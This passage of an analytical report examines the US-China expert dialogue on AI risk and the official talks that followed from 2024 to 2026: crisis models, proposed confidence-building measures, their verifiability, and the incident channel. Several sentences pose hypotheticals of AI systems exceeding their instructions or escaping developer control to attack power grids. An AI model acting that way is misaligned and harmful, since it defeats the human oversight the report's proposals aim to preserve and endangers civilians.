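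Xiao thought that Sisson had touched on the same dilemma when she wrote that nobody can estimate the probability of a crisis. This reading is not convincing, because the difficulty comes from a lack of data rather than suspicion, and two close allies would have it too. Xiao also quoted Sisson as observing that there is no method for creating a hierarchy, but Sisson had written that there are many methods and that states must agree on one.

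The underlying objection holds despite these misreadings. Governments that distrust each other may refuse to share what they know about their own failures, and may suspect that any proposed ranking is an attempt to restrain them. Sisson conceded the point about politics and hoped that relations would not always be so rigid. Her reply is a reasonable defense of doing the intellectual work early, but it does not explain how that work would produce an agreement while the distrust lasts. Xiao herself thought the model could help modestly to reduce the distrust, since a technical discussion about ranking risks would be a constructive way to begin talking and could correct some misperceptions.

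Qi's account of the rivalry is less hopeful. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi argued that the two countries face something worse than a security dilemma, because both hope to use AI to shift the military balance in their favor rather than merely preserve what they have. Reassurance does much less for a rival that wants an advantage than for one that is afraid. If Qi is right, better understanding would not be enough, and the two governments would agree to limits only where each expected to gain more from restraint than from competition.

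Sisson's later work offers a small sign that her model may help people decide what to propose. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that she called for human authority over certain AI-enabled cyberattacks. It explains the danger in terms close to her model's: an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might not know whether its rival had ordered the action.

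### The rounds in Dubai and Munich

Participants in the dialogue were working on similar problems when the essay appeared. The thirteenth round, held in Dubai on November 15 and 16, 2025, had more than 30 participants and focused on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers, according to CISS (2025). The fourteenth round, held in Munich on February 11 and 12, 2026, drew more than 40 people and covered the subject again, according to CISS (2026).

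Tiers and Sisson's rankings both help decide which dangers deserve attention first, but tiers can require less precision. If governments reserved the top tier for anything that could kill millions of people, AI in nuclear command would belong there whether the yearly probability was 0.005 or 0.001. CISS has not said whether the teams' tiers depend on severity, probability or something else. Its notices of the two rounds do not mention Sisson's essay, and the teams had been defining risk terms since at least February 2025. She may have influenced the discussion of tiers, or the essay may have grown out of the same conversations.

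The teams also kept using scenarios, although Sisson had hoped to shift discussion from describing events to concepts. In Dubai they ran exercises on two problems. The first was inconsistent behavior by AI systems, which would count as a technical failure in her model if the system was military. The second was the threat that non-state actors such as terrorist groups pose to national security. The model is less helpful for this problem because it includes only technical failures and government uses as causes of a crisis. If terrorists hijacked a military drone and attacked a city, the harmed state might well retaliate against the drone's owner, and the later phases would follow as Sisson describes, but the hijacking would not obviously fit either cause. Sun had suggested classifying risks by who starts them, with non-state actors as a separate group. Members of both delegations wrote about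 the subject in another joint publication, Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

The Munich agenda went further beyond military systems. The experts discussed AI's effects on nuclear and biological security, as well as methods of alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They were also still clarifying the meaning of "loss of control" three weeks after Brookings and CISS had added to their glossaries. Sisson's definition of an AI-powered military crisis would not cover an incident in which a civilian AI model escaped its developer's control and shut down a power grid, even if it harmed many civilians.

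## Proposed agreements and what an unofficial channel can achieve, 2024–2026

Sisson has said little in public about what the dialogue itself can achieve. Her clearest statement is about her own model, which she offered at the end of the 2025 exchange as groundwork for cooperation "when the time is right."

In this modest view, experts cannot make two governments cooperate, but they can have ideas ready in case the governments decide to. This approach depends on the politics changing and on officials then using the work. The politics changed quickly. By late November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times that year and had agreed to official talks on AI. Whether officials used the experts' work is much harder to establish.

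Two of Sisson's colleagues were more ambitious. Kahl wanted the governments to look for "no-regrets" measures, steps worth taking even if the other side does little in return. Sun thought Track II talks between experts, and Track 1.5 talks that also include officials, could gradually build the knowledge and consensus needed for binding agreements.

### What the members have proposed

Kahl's reply to Sisson contains the longest list of proposals, many of them for exchanging information. The two countries would develop a common way of classifying failures and incidents, and would define what counts as accidentally or deliberately disrupting or destroying a system's function. They would share their principles for testing military AI and how they document it, but not code. They would warn each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and share safety lessons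 afterwards. They would also agree in advance on how to communicate when an AI-enabled system does something its operators did not intend.

The remaining proposals are promises about conduct. In routine encounters, such as when fighters intercept a patrol aircraft, a human would have to authorize any use of weapons. Neither side would use AI to fake or manipulate official communications, and both would agree on how to authenticate text and voice messages. Otherwise, an officer who heard a familiar voice on the line during a crisis could not be sure it was real. Kahl also wanted the two countries to supplement the 2024 Biden–Xi statement by promising not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces.

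Sun and Xiao both called for "red lines" but meant different things. Sun wanted the major powers to put certain military uses of AI strictly off limits so that they would become taboo, but did not name the uses. Xiao wanted each country to define the sensitive areas in which it will not cooperate, and then stop expanding them, so that the two countries could work together on less sensitive matters such as safety principles. Officials who agreed to discuss "red lines" might therefore find that one side expected to negotiate bans on military uses while the other expected to settle which topics to exclude from cooperation.

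In September 2026, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which pairs an American perspective from Sisson with a Chinese one from Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University who has also taken part in the dialogue. Neither author necessarily endorses the other's proposals. According to AsiaOne, Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted red lines to stop AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and further protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also called for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", which the two glossaries define differently.

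Sisson's rule is weaker than Kahl's on nuclear command. If an American general ordered an AI tool to disable China's missile-warning network, the order would satisfy Sisson's rule, because a human gave it, but would break Kahl's. Governments might find her rule easier to accept because they would not have to give up a military option. In the terms of her own model, however, it guards against accidental and unauthorized attacks but not intentional ones. It also covers only the start of an attack, so a person could approve a strike on one server and the tool could then spread to a hospital network without anyone's approval.

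Most of these proposals would be hard to verify. The table gives a rough judgment of what each country could learn about the other's compliance without inspecting its systems.

| Measure | Proposer | What the other country could check |
|---|---|---|
| Common classification of incidents | Kahl | Whether a text exists, but not whether anyone applies it honestly |
| Exchange of testing principles | Kahl | What the documents contain, but not whether engineers follow them |
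| Notice of AI-enabled exercises | Kahl | Whether notice came before a visible exercise, but rarely whether AI controlled the drones |
| Authentication of official messages | Kahl | Whether the method works, each time the two sides use it |
| Human authorization in routine encounters | Kahl | Whether a weapon fired, but not who or what decided to fire it |
| No AI interference with nuclear command | Kahl | Possibly the intrusion, but hardly the part AI played in it |
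| Human authority to start certain cyberattacks | Sisson | Possibly the attack, but not whether a person started it |
| Military hotline for AI incidents | Jiang | Whether anyone answers |

The measures that are easiest to check restrict the other country least, but pledges that are harder to check can still be useful. A promise of human authorization in routine encounters could become a standing order to pilots and ship captains, and neither side would gain much by breaking it, since neither wants shots fired during an intercept. The pledge on nuclear command would be harder to keep in a war, when a government might gain a great deal by blinding its enemy. A government that kept the promise while its rival cheated would regret it, so Kahl's "no-regrets" label suits his exchanges of information better than it suits this pledge.

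### The nuclear statement of November 2024

The best evidence that the dialogue has influenced governments is the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024. Kahl and Hass had published the experts' agreement on the same principle seven months earlier, and Kahl has linked the statement to the dialogue. The link is plausible because the dates fit and the two institutes had been sending summaries of their talks to government departments.

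But the American government already held this position. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of US nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* also finds this language in later American proposals to other countries. Kahl was the Pentagon's senior policy official when the review came out. The principle may therefore have passed from the American government to the dialogue.

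The dialogue is more likely to have mattered in Beijing. China's 2021 position paper on military AI called for human control of weapons in general. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, which Washington evidently thought Beijing had not yet done. Xi endorsed the principle six months later. The Chinese experts may have helped to persuade their government, but American diplomats were also asking for the commitment directly. China may also have found it easy to agree, if it never intended to let a machine launch its missiles. The timing fits all of these explanations, and only an account from inside the Chinese government could show which was decisive.

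At least on the American account, the dialogue had shown before the leaders met that Chinese experts with close ties to the state could accept the principle. This narrower claim has better support, and knowing this would have helped an American official decide whether to raise the principle with Xi.

The leaders also agreed to less than American policy already required. The 2022 review covered actions critical to "informing" the president's decision and those that carry it out, but the joint statement covered only the decision to use the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls the result a "nonbinding consensus" and warns that AI elsewhere in the command system could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by AsiaOne, considered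 the statement an important point of agreement but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

### The official talks

The American and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Hass later called it "shambolic". The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not meet on AI again before Biden left office.

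After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, the first session took place that September within the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a formal dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

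The two governments used different names for the subject. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The officials presumably knew what they were discussing, but most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humans. A lawyer using that definition to read the American text could conclude that the channel excludes accidents with ordinary AI systems.

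The channel is still vague. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* added that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Kahl's classification of incidents and standard procedures for communication would supply much of the missing detail, although he designed them for military systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has spoken for the American side, described something closer to civilian AI safety. In a November 10 speech, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

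Military incidents may go through a separate channel. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the governments had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The military channel would be the obvious one to use if a navy's drone sank a ferry, and the AI channel if a company's model escaped and attacked a foreign power grid. But an incident involving a cyber tool that a company built and an army operated could go through either, and officials might lose time in a crisis deciding whom to call.

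Jiang's hotline proposal appeared only about two weeks before the September announcement, so the article was probably not the origin of the idea. Bessent was already working on the channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, and the experts may have been writing for an agenda they knew about. AsiaOne says the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions, but it also reported in mid-September that neither government had publicly endorsed the members' proposals.

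Chinese officials might not answer a hotline during a crisis. They refused to answer calls from their American counterparts during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Jiang wanted a hotline because automated cyber exchanges might escalate too fast for humans to intervene, so a reply that takes days would come too late. Leaders could approve a few messages in advance, such as "this was not an ordered attack, and we are investigating", and let duty officers send them. The receiving government would still have to decide whether to believe the message. Sun suggested that crisis channels include technical means of telling a real failure from a hostile act, but sharing the necessary evidence could reveal how the AI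 system works.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes more than one version of the commitment. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first would require human involvement every time a ship's automatic gun fired at an incoming missile, while the second would let a general order an invasion and leave every later choice of target to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

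Either version would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. It is unclear whether the separate AI session due in November took place. On November 23, Brookings held an online discussion of how the governments were carrying the dialogue and the channel forward, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*

### Arguments for and against Track II

Edelman's case for unofficial talks is partly about time, and the record supports him. Between the Geneva meeting in May 2024 and the trade talks of September 2026, the governments made one short statement about nuclear weapons and agreed to talk again. Over roughly the same period, the experts held several rounds of talks, wrote definitions of risk and ran exercises on AI failures. Officials who must now decide what counts as an incident could start from that work.

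Deniability, which Edelman also values, makes it easier for a government to adopt something a rival's experts helped to write. It also means that outsiders can rarely tell whether the dialogue has had any effect. Members can cite a government statement that resembles their work, as Kahl did with the nuclear principle, but the resemblance doesn't show influence when officials already held the same view.

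Xiao wants to rebuild trust first, while Edelman relies on mutual interest, and the Shenzhen agreement so far supports Edelman's view. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and in the same interview defended American limits on the chips China may buy. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The two leaders therefore found a common interest, but showed little sign of greater trust. However, they agreed only on a principle, and neither can check whether the other follows it. Xiao may still be right about measures that would require each side to reveal more.

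The simplest objection to the dialogue is that it may be only talk. Its general principles mostly restate positions that governments already held, and it is not obvious who in Washington would take up the more specific proposals. AsiaOne notes that China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while American responsibility is spread across several agencies. The Treasury secretary is the public face of the official dialogue, so an expert with a proposal about fighter intercepts or nuclear command would have to find someone else to adopt it. The planned military memorandum may offer a better route for such proposals. The objection would be stronger if the talks were expensive or displaced official ones, but there is no evidence of either.

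Security is a more serious worry because the discussions that build the most confidence may also reveal the most. A memo on how image-recognition systems fail could reassure a rival that its authors understand the danger, but if it described a weakness in a fielded system, the rival could exploit that weakness to hide tanks. This is presumably why Kahl proposed exchanging testing processes and not code. That limit reduces the security risk, but neither side would learn whether a particular weapon is safe.

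The dialogue also has few participants from technical fields or industry. Members who have spoken about it in public are mostly former officials and scholars of security or law. The lack of technical participants matters more now than it did when the subject was whether a human should approve a missile launch. The official channel now covers incidents with advanced models, and engineers at the company that built the model would probably be the first to notice one. Former officials can plan how a government should respond to a warning, but they need those engineers to tell them how soon a warning could arrive and how certain it would be.
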